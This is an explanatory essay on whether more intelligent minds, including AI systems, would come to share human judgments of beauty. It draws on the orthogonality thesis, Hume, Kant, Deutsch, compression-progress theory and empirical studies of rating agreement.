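# Does greater intelligence bring convergence on human aesthetic judgments?

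## What the question asks and how agreement in taste is measured

The orthogonality thesis, a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he pictured intelligence and motivation as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point.

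Most of the debate is about whether a very intelligent machine would work out what is morally good and then want it. The same question arises for beauty. People partly agree about which faces, landscapes and melodies are beautiful, and a different kind of mind might or might not come to share those judgments as it grew more capable. Philosophers have begun to treat this as a practical question too. Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, argues that the problem of aligning AI with human values, as usually framed, includes aesthetic values as well as moral ones. However, she thinks full agreement between people and machines would be unwelcome in art.

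### What the thesis claims

Bostrom defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". By that definition, an agent whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on a beach can be highly intelligent if it is good at finding ways to count them. He allows a few exceptions to his thesis, one of which is that a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated set of motives. Human taste is complicated, so it may require some minimum intelligence. That would be consistent with the thesis, which still allows minds far above that minimum to lack human taste.

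The claim is about which agents could exist. Bostrom notes in a footnote that it leaves open how hard it would be in practice to give a superintelligent agent a particular goal. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, also describes it as a statement about possible designs, and distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, for every achievable goal there is a possible agent that pursues it. In the strong form, the agent's design need not be contorted or handicapped, and pursuing the goal is no harder than working out how to achieve it. Applied to beauty, the weak form requires only that there could be one highly intelligent mind indifferent to everything humans find beautiful. The strong form would be false if such indifference always made a mind less capable.

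The orthogonality thesis is about which AI systems are possible, not which ones developers will produce. *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that any method of growing an AI makes some preferences easier to instil than others. The thesis allows an agent's intelligence to carry information about its goals, though the word "orthogonal" may suggest otherwise because statisticians use it for uncorrelated variables. Even if every capable system ever trained loved Vermeer, a capable system that hated Vermeer would still be possible and the thesis would stand, but the record would help predict the next system's taste.

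Nearly all the available evidence concerns how likely capable minds are to have human-like taste, because experiments can only sample existing minds. Experiments can show whether such taste is common or rare among those minds. A single clear case of a highly capable system without it would confirm that such systems are possible, but experiments can hardly ever show that they are impossible.

### What counts as an aesthetic judgment

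In experiments, an aesthetic judgment is a rating or choice of something as more or less beautiful, pleasing or well made. Philosophers usually require more. In its account of David Hume and Immanuel Kant, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) describes a judgment of beauty as one that rests on felt pleasure and claims to be correct. On this view, someone who gets no pleasure from Shakespeare's sonnets is mistaken, while someone who dislikes Canary wine is not. A machine without feelings would make no aesthetic judgments in this fuller sense, however closely its scores matched human ones. Since no experiment on AI has settled whether machines feel anything, this report has to use the experimental definition.

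Kant also held that pleasure in beauty neither arises from desire nor produces it. If he was right, taste may not be a goal in Bostrom's sense, since an agent could enjoy sunsets and do nothing to see more of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds it plausible that this pleasure doesn't arise from desire, but doubtful that it produces none. Psychologists are more critical of Kant's claim. *The Nature of Beauty* (Skov and Nadal, 2021), a review of behavioural and brain research, reports that judgments of beauty engage the same reward regions as other pleasures, and that evaluations of this general kind also trigger "wanting", which draws people towards the object. The orthogonality thesis is relevant only to likings that guide an agent's actions.

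No biological marker identifies a brain state as an experience of beauty, as Skov and Nadal point out, so every study of people depends on what they report or choose. The wording of the question makes some difference. When the two researchers had people rate photographs of interiors, pleasure ratings accounted for 58% of the variance in beauty ratings. In another of their experiments, people made more mistakes on a memory task while judging the beauty of paintings than while judging how much they liked them. Studies of "liking", "attractiveness" and "beauty" therefore measure closely related but not identical things, and small differences between their results deserve little weight.

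### Three meanings of convergence

A forger who has spent thirty years selling fake Impressionists might always know what each buyer will pay and which of two paintings he will prefer, yet dislike every picture she has sold.

The forger shows complete *convergence of knowledge*, meaning that she predicts other people's aesthetic judgments accurately, whether or not she cares about them. She shows no *convergence of taste*, because her own choices don't favour what the buyers find beautiful. *Convergence of representation* lies between the two and concerns how her mind encodes pictures. To forge well, she has to see what buyers see, such as the broken brushwork, the balance of warm and cool colour, and which paintings resemble which. A scientist with a good enough scanner might learn to identify the buyers' favourites from the patterns in her brain. This could work even if she had never thought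 about buyers, as long as she had needed the same features for another job, such as restoring old paintings.

Only convergence of taste bears directly on the orthogonality thesis. A believer in the thesis should expect convergence of knowledge, because people's preferences are facts about the world and a more intelligent agent is better at predicting facts. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of a superintelligence that wants only tiny titanium cubes. It could predict exactly which jokes a person would laugh at and have no interest in humour. Convergence of representation bears on the thesis indirectly. If a mind already encodes the features on which human taste depends, human taste is presumably easier to instil in it, by design or by accident. Some theorists expect a wide range of learners to arrive at such features because they are useful for prediction.

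Experiments easily confuse these meanings. An AI model that rates a painting 8 out of 10 for beauty may be predicting human opinion or expressing something closer to a preference, and the rating alone can't show which. Evidence of taste has to come from what a system chooses when nobody has asked it to guess what people like.

### How AI models learn

The AI models are neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. A picture enters the first layer as a list of numbers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones for the next. During training, an algorithm measures the error in the network's output and adjusts the weights to reduce it, repeating this over a vast number of examples. Nobody specifies what the units should detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in a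 network for images, early layers may learn to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The activity of a layer is the network's representation of the picture, and researchers can test whether it predicts human beauty ratings.

Developers first pre-train large models on an enormous body of text, images or sound. They may then fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images. Developers also train models on human feedback, reinforcing the outputs that people prefer. Often they fit a reward model to a sample of human choices and use its scores in place of people's judgments. All of this deliberately puts human preferences into a model, so its later agreement with people is weak evidence that intelligence alone produced that agreement.

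A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, so a researcher can show it two photographs and ask which is more beautiful. Its answers may reflect human opinions in its pre-training data. Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *The perceptual primacy of feeling* for CLIP, a related OpenAI model that does not write answers but learned to match 400 million images with their captions. When a caption mentions a beautiful sunset, CLIP is trained on a human judgment along with the picture. Conwell and colleagues therefore distinguish CLIP from purely visual networks, which learn to sort images into object categories or learn from images without labels.

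### Stand-ins for intelligence

No study can turn intelligence up and hold everything else still, so researchers make do with substitutes.

Among people, test scores stand in for intelligence. But Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds. In his example, the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, yet their brains had nearly identical architecture. If high scorers agree about art more than low scorers do, that result covers only a narrow range of minds, and they may agree partly because they had similar schooling.

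Comparisons between species cover a wider range of intelligence. But Bostrom expects evolved creatures to share motives related to food, injury, predators, mates and offspring, so a preference common to birds and humans may come from these motives rather than from intelligence. Species also differ in their eyes and ears, so intelligence is only one possible explanation when their tastes differ.

AI models differ most from people, but their intelligence is the hardest to measure reliably. The usual proxy is scale, meaning the size of a model and of its training. That was reasonable for about a decade, since larger training runs drove most of the progress. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from further training after the initial stage and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Small models can also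 acquire abilities by training on the outputs of large ones. Scores on capability tests are flawed too, because test questions leak into training data and because models are so uneven, excellent at some hard tasks and poor at some easy ones, that no single number captures how capable they are.

A bigger model has usually been trained on more pictures that people chose to take and keep, and on more writing that praises such pictures. If its ratings of beauty are closer to human ratings, greater intelligence and greater exposure are both possible causes, and comparing models by size alone cannot show which is responsible.

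### Measuring agreement

Suppose a hundred people rate the same pictures from 1 to 7. The correlation coefficient, *r*, is the basic tool for comparing two sets of ratings, and runs from −1 to 1. It equals 1 when the two sets rise and fall together along a straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variance in one set that a linear prediction from the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 25%. The correlation doesn't depend on how generous each rater is overall, so a harsh critic's ratings can correlate perfectly with a kind one's if both put the pictures in the same order with the same spacing.

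Researchers measure how far people share a taste by correlating each rater's ratings with the mean of everyone else's, then averaging the results. This average is the mean-minus-one correlation. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, applied it to voices and, for reference, recalculated it from earlier data on images, with results of 0.31 for artworks, 0.60 for landscapes and 0.85 for faces. They warn against Cronbach's alpha, an older statistic that rises with the number of raters and can be high even when individuals agree very little.

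Split-half reliability is a measure of how steady the mean ratings are. The researcher divides the raters at random into two groups, averages the ratings within each, and correlates the two sets of averages, usually many times over with different divisions. Because each group contains only half the people, the Spearman–Brown formula then adjusts the result upwards:

reliability = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

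If the halves correlate at 0.67, the full group's mean ratings have a reliability of about 0.8.

Mean ratings can be highly reliable even when individual raters agree little. If any two of a hundred raters correlate at only 0.1, each correlates at about 0.30 with the mean of the other 99, yet the mean ratings have a reliability of 0.92, because individual likes and dislikes cancel out in the average. Conwell and colleagues found the same pattern for a set of images of art, faces, landscapes and buildings, with a mean-minus-one correlation of 0.46 and a reliability of 0.86.

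Reliability matters once somebody tries to predict the ratings. If the mean would shift with a different group of raters, no predictor can match it perfectly, and the best attainable score is called the noise ceiling. Conwell and colleagues take the split-half reliability as their ceiling and define a measure called explainable variance explained:

explainable variance explained = (correlation of predictions with mean ratings)² / (reliability)²

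In an invented example, a predictor correlates 0.6 with mean ratings whose reliability is 0.8. Squaring the correlation gives 0.36, so the predictor explains 36% of the variance. Squaring the reliability gives 0.64, so 64% of the variance can be explained. Dividing 0.36 by 0.64 gives 0.5625, so the predictor explains about 56% of the explainable variance.

This measure scores predictors too highly when ratings are noisy. In classical test theory, a perfect predictor of the underlying average would correlate with the observed mean at the square root of the reliability. The explainable share would then be 0.8 rather than 0.64, and the same predictor would score 45%. Conwell and colleagues found a reliability of 0.99 for beauty ratings of their larger image set, and at that level the two methods give nearly the same score.

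Predicting mean ratings means predicting shared taste, the part of a person's judgments that agrees with other people's. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* distinguishes this from private taste, which comes from a person's own history, and credits the psychologist Hönekopp with a way of estimating the proportions of the two. Such estimates need repeated ratings from the same people, because someone who disagrees with the group may have a settled preference or may just be inconsistent. Skov and Nadal note that the same person can find a thing beautiful on one occasion and not on another. Where private taste is large, as it is for artworks, there is little common human taste for another mind to converge on, and a predictor that reaches the noise ceiling for the group may still predict any one person's ratings poorly.

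## Philosophical arguments for and against convergence on beauty

Hume and Kant both tried to explain how a judgment of taste could rest on a feeling and still be better or worse than someone else's. More recently, the physicist David Deutsch has argued that some beauty is objective. A believer in convergence can draw on all three, but only Deutsch intended his argument to apply beyond human minds.

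### Hume's practised judges

Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, starts from a puzzle. Common sense holds that there is no disputing about tastes, because a feeling refers to nothing outside itself and so cannot be mistaken. Yet nobody takes seriously a reader who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton. Hume's solution runs roughly as follows:

1. Beauty is a feeling and not a quality in objects, but certain qualities in objects are naturally fitted to produce that feeling.
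2. Human minds share an "internal fabric", so the same qualities tend to please everyone whose faculties are in good order.
3. Much disagreement comes from faults in the judges. They miss fine details, lack practice, have compared too few works, are prejudiced, or reason badly.
4. The joint verdict of critics without these faults is therefore the standard of taste.

Hume illustrates delicacy, his term for the ability to notice fine detail, with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel and call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Greater intelligence might well improve delicacy, along with the ability to compare works and follow a complicated plot. Hume thinks that a sensible person with experience of an art can almost always judge its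 beauty, which is as close as he comes to claiming that intelligence brings taste.

But the story is about perception, and a third drinker might taste both the leather and the iron and like the wine more because of them. Hume rules this out for people by appealing to the makeup they share. He makes no such claim for other beings, and writes that "in each creature, there is a sound and a defective state". A healthy alien would presumably set the standard for aliens. Sharper senses and better judgment would then bring each species closer to its own standard without bringing the standards closer together.

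Hume's critics have also accused him of arguing in a circle, since good critics seem to be the ones who like good works, and good works the ones that good critics like. He replies that whether a person is sensible and free of prejudice is a question of fact. This reply works less well for delicacy, because he thinks the best test of it is how a critic responds to works that many nations and ages have agreed to admire. A machine with superb perception but inhuman likings would fail that test simply for not being human. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* finds a second standard in the essay, the general rules of art, and examines how they relate to the critics' joint verdict. Hume derives those rules from what has pleased people in the past. Any good student of human history could learn them without enjoying a single poem, so agreement on them would be convergence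 in knowledge only.

Hume's evidence for lasting agreement is also mixed. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and still pleased readers in Paris and London two thousand years later. But Hume thought ranking John Bunyan with Joseph Addison was as absurd as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife, and later critics have mostly rated Bunyan the greater writer. Hume also thought that many preferences can't be judged by any standard. In his example, a reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age.

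### Kant's shared faculties

Kant, in *On the Aesthetic Taste*, an extract from his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), tries to derive agreement from the requirements of knowledge itself. When a person sees a green square, the imagination gathers what the senses deliver, and the understanding supplies the concepts "green" and "square" that organise it. Kant thinks that a beautiful object brings the two faculties into the same harmony without any particular concept in charge. He calls this "free play", and identifies pleasure in beauty with the feeling of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* reconstructs an argument with these steps:

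1. Anyone who perceives that an object is green may demand that others agree.
2. This demand is legitimate only if others share the mental conditions that make such knowledge possible.
3. Free play is a manifestation of those same conditions.
4. Anyone who takes pleasure in free play may therefore demand that others share the pleasure.

If Kant's argument works, any being that can know things might seem to have taste too. The most serious objection is a dilemma. If free play occurs in all perception, everything should look beautiful. If free play requires something more than knowledge does, people could share everything required for knowledge and still not share the pleasure. Most of Kant's defenders accept that free play requires something more. Among them, Henry Allison reads Kant as showing only that claims to agreement can be legitimate in general, without justifying any particular claim.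 A few other defenders accept that a person may legitimately find any object beautiful, and some commentators think the dilemma defeats the argument.

The dilemma is even more serious when applied to other kinds of mind. If free play accompanies all knowledge, an intelligent alien would experience it but would have no reason to prefer a Vermeer to a car park. If free play requires some further ingredient, the alien could lack that ingredient no matter how intelligent it was.

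Kant limited his claim about beauty to beings who are both animal and rational, which excludes pure spirits, whereas he thought the good concerns every rational being. A computer program has no obvious animal side, so it may be excluded too. Even among people, Kant doubted that colours and musical tones give everyone the same pleasure, and he rested his claim on form, such as the drawing in a painting. He also presented agreement as something people demand of one another rather than as a prediction, and a demand can be justified even if nobody meets it. He denied that rules or proofs could compel anyone to find a thing beautiful, so on his view skill at prediction and planning would not be enough for a mind to reason its way to taste.

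### Deutsch's flowers

Bees have an obvious reason to like flowers, but people also reliably find flowers beautiful, and evolution did not shape flowers to attract them. OnFiction (2012), an online magazine about the psychology of fiction, describes this as the puzzle behind "Why are Flowers Beautiful?", a chapter of Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*. A review of the book, The Independent's *The Beginning of Infinity*, summarises his answer, which amounts to this:

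1. Members of one species can communicate easily. A single chemical is enough to attract a moth to its mate.
2. A plant and an insect are too different for this, so a flower needs a signal that both can arrive at independently.
3. Objective beauty provides one, in the form of graded curves, symmetry with subtle variations, and harmonious colours.
4. Individual humans are as different from one another, in signalling terms, as a plant is from an animal. They need the same standard, and so they recognise it in flowers.

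Deutsch accepts that part of taste is subjective and learned. If he is right, the rest should be available to any creature that has to communicate across a comparable gap, including an alien or a machine.

The argument depends on the doubtful claim that flowers needed an objective standard. Plants and their pollinators evolved together for many millions of years, long enough to develop a code of their own. A bee has to spot a flower among leaves, tell it from other flowers and remember that it held nectar, and any conspicuous, memorable pattern would serve. Some flowers attract flies by smelling of rotting meat, a signal that works between plant and insect but disgusts people. Yet people admire the peacock's tail and the nightingale's song, which are signals within a single species. Deutsch could answer that objective beauty is one way of signalling among several, but then flowers did not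 have to use it, and his argument needs that necessity to reach a conclusion about all minds. Gardeners have also spent centuries breeding roses and tulips to please people, which explains some of their appeal without an objective standard.

Even if Deutsch is right about flowers, beauty's usefulness as a signal would give it only instrumental value. A bee visits a flower for food, and a mind might similarly use beauty as a common language for dealing with strangers without valuing it for its own sake.

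### The humour analogy

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues against convergence through a dialogue between two birds. Their species feels deeply that a nest is "correct" only if it holds a prime number of stones. The boy bird worries that this feeling must be arbitrary if aliens don't share it.

The girl bird compares correct nests to jokes. Good jokes have some complicated property that the birds' brains compute. Whether a joke has this property is a fact about the joke, and an alien could learn to compute it. The birds' delight in the property is a separate fact about birds, and it came from an odd evolutionary history that most aliens would not repeat. An alien that never laughs has therefore made no mistake about which jokes are funny, and could not be argued into laughing. Replacing "funny" with "beautiful" gives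 the orthogonality argument applied to taste. The girl bird still allows that one bird may have a better sense of humour than another, by a measure that exists inside birds, which is close to Hume's position extended to aliens.

The boy bird objects that a rich civilisation could very easily give itself a sense of humour, so it would surely want one. She replies that such aliens might add new goals to themselves, but would have no reason to pick that one over others that served their existing goals better. The same reply applies to the hope that a superintelligence would at least want to find out what it was missing by not sharing the human sense of beauty, since it could find out in complete detail and still not regard it as a loss.

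How far the analogy holds depends on whether beauty is more like humour or friendship. The girl bird thinks love and friendship are less complicated and accidental than humour, and expects them in quite a few evolved species, though she is less hopeful about machines. A liking for symmetry or consonant chords might be more like friendship in this respect, but the dialogue contains no evidence either way. If beauty is like friendship, many aliens will share some human tastes, but those that don't still won't be mistaken.

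People easily assume that nonhuman minds would share human judgments of beauty. In an interview for the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *The Art of Misalignment*, Helliwell discusses the old pulp-magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off an attractive woman in a torn dress. The artists gave the monster a human idea of who is attractive, although a creature so different from us might have been attracted to something else entirely.

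### What denying the thesis would require

In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong asks what would have to be true if the orthogonality thesis were false. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be an idiot, and goals so complicated that they would cripple any agent. His narrower thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. Someone who denies this must hold that there is at least one such goal that no efficient agent in the real world could have.

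If it were impossible to create a capable agent that aims to fill the world with things humans find ugly, then even a being with unlimited intelligence and the same aim would fail to design one. So would a human society that spent a million years and vast resources trying. No pattern of training or evolutionary pressure could produce such an agent either. Armstrong considers these claims extraordinarily strong, and leaves it to his opponents to name a goal that no capable agent could have and defend the claims.

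*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a related argument, which suggests that a mind could understand human beauty without pursuing it. People can pursue almost anything for pay. If a film studio hired a gifted designer to create the ugliest hotel lobby imaginable, she would use all her knowledge of beauty to avoid making it beautiful. Another mind could do the same calculations without being paid, making ugly lobbies for their own sake and just as skilfully.

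Armstrong separates two ways in which the thesis could fail, which he calls incompleteness and convergence. Incompleteness means there are some goals that no superintelligence designed by humans could have. Convergence means all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness is enough to refute the thesis and is the more plausible of the two. Convergence requires that designers fail to prevent it even when they foresee it and do everything they can. Armstrong also asks why failed attempts to give a superintelligence a particular goal should all lead to the same few goals, when accidents and faulty designs might just as well lead to many different ones.

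He quotes an online commentator who wondered how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The same question about beauty is nearly as awkward for believers in convergence. Chess players have a strong sense of what makes a game beautiful, but programs that choose moves only to win now play far better than they do. Believers in convergence can reply that chess programs are narrow and that only general intelligence brings taste, but they would then need to explain what generality adds.

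Armstrong likens the orthogonality thesis to Hume's view that reason and morality are independent. Both sides therefore draw on Hume's ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* warns that readers who focus on his 1757 essay on taste miss how closely his aesthetics is connected to the rest of his philosophy. Read alongside his account of reason, the essay gives little support to the idea that intelligence alone could produce a liking for anything.

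### Between independence and convergence

Armstrong's argument is about which minds are possible, but a possible mind may still be very improbable. There are reasons to expect capable machines to have something like human taste. A company that sells an image generator wants it to favour what customers like. Learning some abilities might also produce motives. If the only practical way to predict which melodies move people were to build a system that responds to melodies in the same way, any system that could make those predictions would also share the taste. Yudkowsky and Soares expect nearly the opposite from current training methods. They think the preferences that are unusually easy to instil are complex, weird and unintended. Both positions are predictions about how training works, so they can't be settled by showing which minds are possible.

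Supporters of the obliqueness thesis, another intermediate position, question whether values and intelligence are separate axes. They hold that growing intelligence tends to change an agent's values, but not so much that all agents end up with the same ones. This view contradicts Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis but casts only limited doubt on the weak form.

One reason for the view is that people express their values in terms of a picture of the world, and learning changes that picture. Suppose a collector who cares only for original paintings learns that assistants did half the work on her favourite and that restorers repainted the face. She has to decide what she valued all along, and her old preference doesn't settle the question. Intelligence also helps people notice inconsistencies. A listener who admires a harsh chord in one composer's work and condemns it in another's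 may revise one judgment after noticing that the chords are the same.

A more technical reason is that an agent's behaviour does not reveal where its beliefs end and its values begin. In the standard model of rational choice, an agent gives each action *a* a score and takes the action with the highest:

score(*a*) = Σ *P*(*w*) × *U*(*a*, *w*)

Here *P*(*w*) is the probability the agent assigns to a state of the world *w*, *U*(*a*, *w*) is the value it places on the result of doing *a* in that state, and the sum runs over all states. Suppose a robot can hang either a red picture or a blue one, tomorrow's light will make only one of the colours visible, and a picture that can't be seen has a value of 0. One robot thinks the two kinds of light are equally likely and values a visible red picture at 2 and a visible blue one at 1, so it scores red at 1 and blue at 0.5. Another robot values either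 picture at 1 when visible but gives red a two-thirds chance of being the visible colour, so it scores red at two-thirds and blue at one-third. Both robots hang the red picture and score it twice as high as the blue one, though only the first prefers red.

Beliefs change as an agent learns, so if nothing separates beliefs from values, values may change too. This inference is shaky, because the two robots may differ internally even if an observer can't tell them apart. The example still matters for experiments on taste, since it shows that even a system's free choices can reflect what it expects as well as what it likes.

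Taste fits the obliqueness thesis fairly well. Practice changes what Hume's critic enjoys, rather than only making him better at satisfying fixed likings. He soon tires of florid writing that pleased him at first, for example. An alien critic with a different mental makeup would also change with practice, but could end up with different tastes. The obliqueness thesis does not specify how far tastes would shift or in which direction. Greater intelligence could even lead minds to converge on a taste that present-day humans would dislike.

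### Taste compared with morality

Believers in moral convergence often argue that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right, and that anyone who sees an act to be right has a reason to do it. The link between judgment and action is much weaker for beauty. Kant imagines living on a desert island where he could conjure a splendid palace just by wishing for it. He would not take even that much trouble if he already had a comfortable hut, but he could still judge the palace beautiful. The good is different in his view, because willing a thing is the same as taking an interest in its existence. Someone who agrees that cruelty is wrong but is cruel anyway seems to be at odds with himself, unlike someone who admires the palace but stays in the hut.

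Hume similarly accepts that some readers prefer comedy to tragedy, but says that it takes "a very violent effort" to approve of conduct one has long condemned, and that he cannot enjoy poems that fail to condemn the vicious behaviour they present. He also notes that everybody praises elegance and condemns affectation because the words already express praise and blame, and that disagreement appears only when critics discuss particular works. He suspects that some of the apparent agreement about morals has the same source. Likewise, a chatbot's praise of elegance is mainly evidence that it knows how people use the word.

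In another respect, convergence is easier to defend for taste than for morality. Morality may require an agent to give up its other aims, so an agent with firm goals has a reason to resist it. A mild fondness for sunsets would interfere very little with those goals. It could also arise from how a mind perceives and learns, without the mind ever concluding that sunsets deserve it.

In *An Axiology of Aesthetics for Existential Risk*, Raval (2023) disputes the idea that beauty moves people less than morality does. Raval argues that a conception of the good rooted in aesthetics would make people more passionate about the world's survival than utilitarianism would, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. This may be true of people who already respond to beauty, but it gives no reason to expect that a mind indifferent to beauty would respond.

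Insight into the truth about beauty seems unlikely to compel capable minds to agree. Anyone who expects convergence on beauty therefore has to argue mainly that something about learning or perceiving would cause such minds to like the same things. This shared taste might also be weak. It would influence an agent that had nothing else at stake, but have no effect whenever beauty conflicted with a stronger goal.

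### Whether full agreement would be desirable

Helliwell's argument is about what people should want from AI, however AI turns out. Human taste changes, sometimes for the better. Her example is Van Gogh, whose paintings became widely admired only later. An AI system that always supplied what people currently like would leave no room for art that they might come to admire in this way. Helliwell therefore supports what the philosopher Martin Peterson calls the moderate value alignment thesis, that AI should share some but not all human values. She does not consider bad art as serious as threats to human life, and she wants closer alignment where art has ethical consequences.

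She also gives reasons to expect some misalignment. AI systems that classify images have tended to rely on texture where people rely on shape. Such a system might learn that people love landscapes and conclude that they like green, when they actually like trees. A machine might also have a different threshold for boredom and produce almost the same picture over and over, treating each tiny change as a worthwhile novelty.

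Other differences could be valuable. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview, Helliwell suggests that AI may create new aesthetic values, though she admits that she can't describe values nobody has yet recognised. Her nearest example is the weirdness of some AI-generated images, such as extra fingers and misplaced facial features. Several artists sought out this weirdness, and she argues that it is interesting partly because the system fails in a way no human would.

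One of the interviewers suggests that innovative art may reveal values people already had. On this view, Van Gogh satisfied a taste the public did not yet know it had, and the ideal machine would be fully aligned with this deeper taste. Helliwell answers that a system that learns from human behaviour could not detect values people have never shown, though she would concede the point if someone found a way for it to do so.

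Van Gogh is a persuasive example because the public eventually came to enjoy his paintings. But if people never came to enjoy a machine's pictures, however long they looked, it would be hard to tell a new aesthetic value from a failure to share human taste. Her argument is strong against tying AI to the preferences people have today, but much weaker against aligning it with the taste they would reach after the practice and comparison that Hume asked of his critics.

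## Theories in which learning leads to shared taste

Capable minds might come to like the same things because of how they learn, even if no argument could compel them to agree about beauty. Any mind that predicts its surroundings has to find patterns in them and store those patterns compactly. The theories of compression progress and processing fluency both explain pleasure as a by-product of this process. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about concepts rather than pleasure, but it implies that capable minds will share many of the concepts that human taste depends on.

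### Compression progress

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) argues that, among comparable things, an observer finds most beautiful the one it can describe in the fewest bits, given what it already knows. A computer can store a picture of a chessboard as a short rule for alternating squares instead of recording every pixel. Similarly, an observer who knows more regularities can describe more things briefly. One who has seen many faces, for example, can store a typical face and record only how each new face differs from it, so a face close to the typical one needs few bits. Schmidhuber thinks this is why many people prefer faces like their own, which they see in the mirror every day.

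Beauty of this kind can be dull. A dark room is extremely easy to describe, but it soon offers nothing more to learn. White noise on a screen is boring for the opposite reason, because nobody can learn to compress it. An interesting thing has a pattern that the observer has not yet grasped but can. If *L*(*D*, *t*) is the number of bits an observer needs at time *t* to describe some data *D*, then

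interest(*D*, *t*) = −d*L*(*D*, *t*)/d*t*

Interest is therefore the rate at which the description gets shorter, or equivalently the rate at which beauty increases. For a machine that learns in steps, the formula becomes

reward = *L*(old) − *L*(new)

where both lengths describe the same data, before and after the learning step. This saving is compression progress. Schmidhuber proposes that the desire for it drives art, music, science and jokes.

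Suppose a strip of floor has 1,000 tiles, each black or white. The last 400 are a mirror image of the first 400, and there is no other pattern. A visitor who sees no pattern needs 1,000 bits to describe the floor, one for each tile. If she notices the mirror image, she needs only 600 bits, ignoring the few that state the rule, and her reward is 1,000 − 600 = 400 bits. The tiler who laid the floor already knew about the mirror image, so he needs 600 bits both before and after looking, and his reward is zero. The floor is now equally beautiful to both, but only the visitor found it interesting. Someone unable to detect mirror images would still need 1,000 bits, and would find the floor neither interesting nor especially beautiful.

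All these people follow the same rule, but they prefer different things because they differ in what they know and can learn. Schmidhuber accepts this and holds that any theory of good art must take the observer into account. He rejects the idea of an objectively ideal balance between the expected and the unexpected. In his view, Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop because its structure is harder to hear, and people who have studied its principles tend to appreciate it more. He also expects artificial observers with different amounts of computing power to disagree about which art is good.

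A more capable learner should tire of a simple tune sooner and find structure where people hear only noise. The digits of pi look random to a simple statistical learner, although a very short program generates all of them. A machine that discovered the program behind such digits would make enormous compression progress and, by Schmidhuber's definition, would find them beautiful, though few people would agree. The theory therefore predicts that a learner's taste will match human taste most closely when its knowledge and limits are roughly human, and less closely when it is either less or more capable.

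Perfect learners, which compress data as far as possible, would nearly agree about which large patterns are simple. By a standard theorem, the shortest descriptions of the same data in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the data. But the simplest picture is a blank one, and nothing would interest a perfect learner, because it would have no progress left to make in compression. No real learner will reach this state, because no general method can find the shortest program that produces given data.

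Greater intelligence may not bring this drive with it. Schmidhuber argues that every intelligent system with goals for the future should be motivated to compress its experience, because past regularities help it predict what comes next. This gives the system a reason to compress things, but not a reason to enjoy doing so. Bostrom's example of an AI that only wants to count grains of sand would look for patterns in beaches and ignore those in string quartets. Schmidhuber recommends building curiosity in from the start, since a learner with limited computing power and rare rewards might take a very long time to discover that curiosity is useful. But if designers have to build the drive in, they could also leave it out, as one would expect from the orthogonality thesis.

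The theory also leaves out much of human taste. Schmidhuber excludes the pleasure of a song that reminds someone of a first kiss, because that pleasure doesn't come from the song's pattern. A machine with the same curiosity and knowledge of music as the listener would still not share that pleasure.

### Processing fluency and the cost of seeing

According to processing fluency theory, people experience the ease of taking in a stimulus as pleasure. Efficient coding theory offers an explanation for why some sights are easier to take in than others. Brains use a lot of energy, so evolution and learning should favour codes that represent common sights with little neural activity. In *Less is more*, Tang, Cunningham and Walther (2025) estimate from earlier work that the brain uses 20% of the body's energy and that vision uses about 44% of that. They then tested whether people prefer images that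 the visual system uses less energy to process.

Tang and colleagues used 4,914 photographs of objects and scenes, each rated by an average of about 50 people for how much they enjoyed looking at it. They ran the photographs through VGG19, a neural network trained to sort images into 1,000 categories, and counted the units each photograph activated as a stand-in for energy use. Photographs that activated more units tended to have lower ratings, with a rank correlation of −0.16. A model that gave each of the network's 19 layers its own weight predicted the ratings of photographs left out of the fitting with a correlation of 0.37, explaining 13.3% of the variance. Summing the strength of the activity instead of counting active units raised the correlation to 0.40.

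They also analysed brain scans of four people who had viewed the photographs. In six visual regions, activity was negatively correlated with enjoyment. The correlations were statistically significant but small, ranging from −0.03 to −0.10. The strongest was in the parahippocampal place area, which helps people recognise scenes, and it accounted for about 1% of the variance. A combination of regions predicted enjoyment with a correlation of 0.185.

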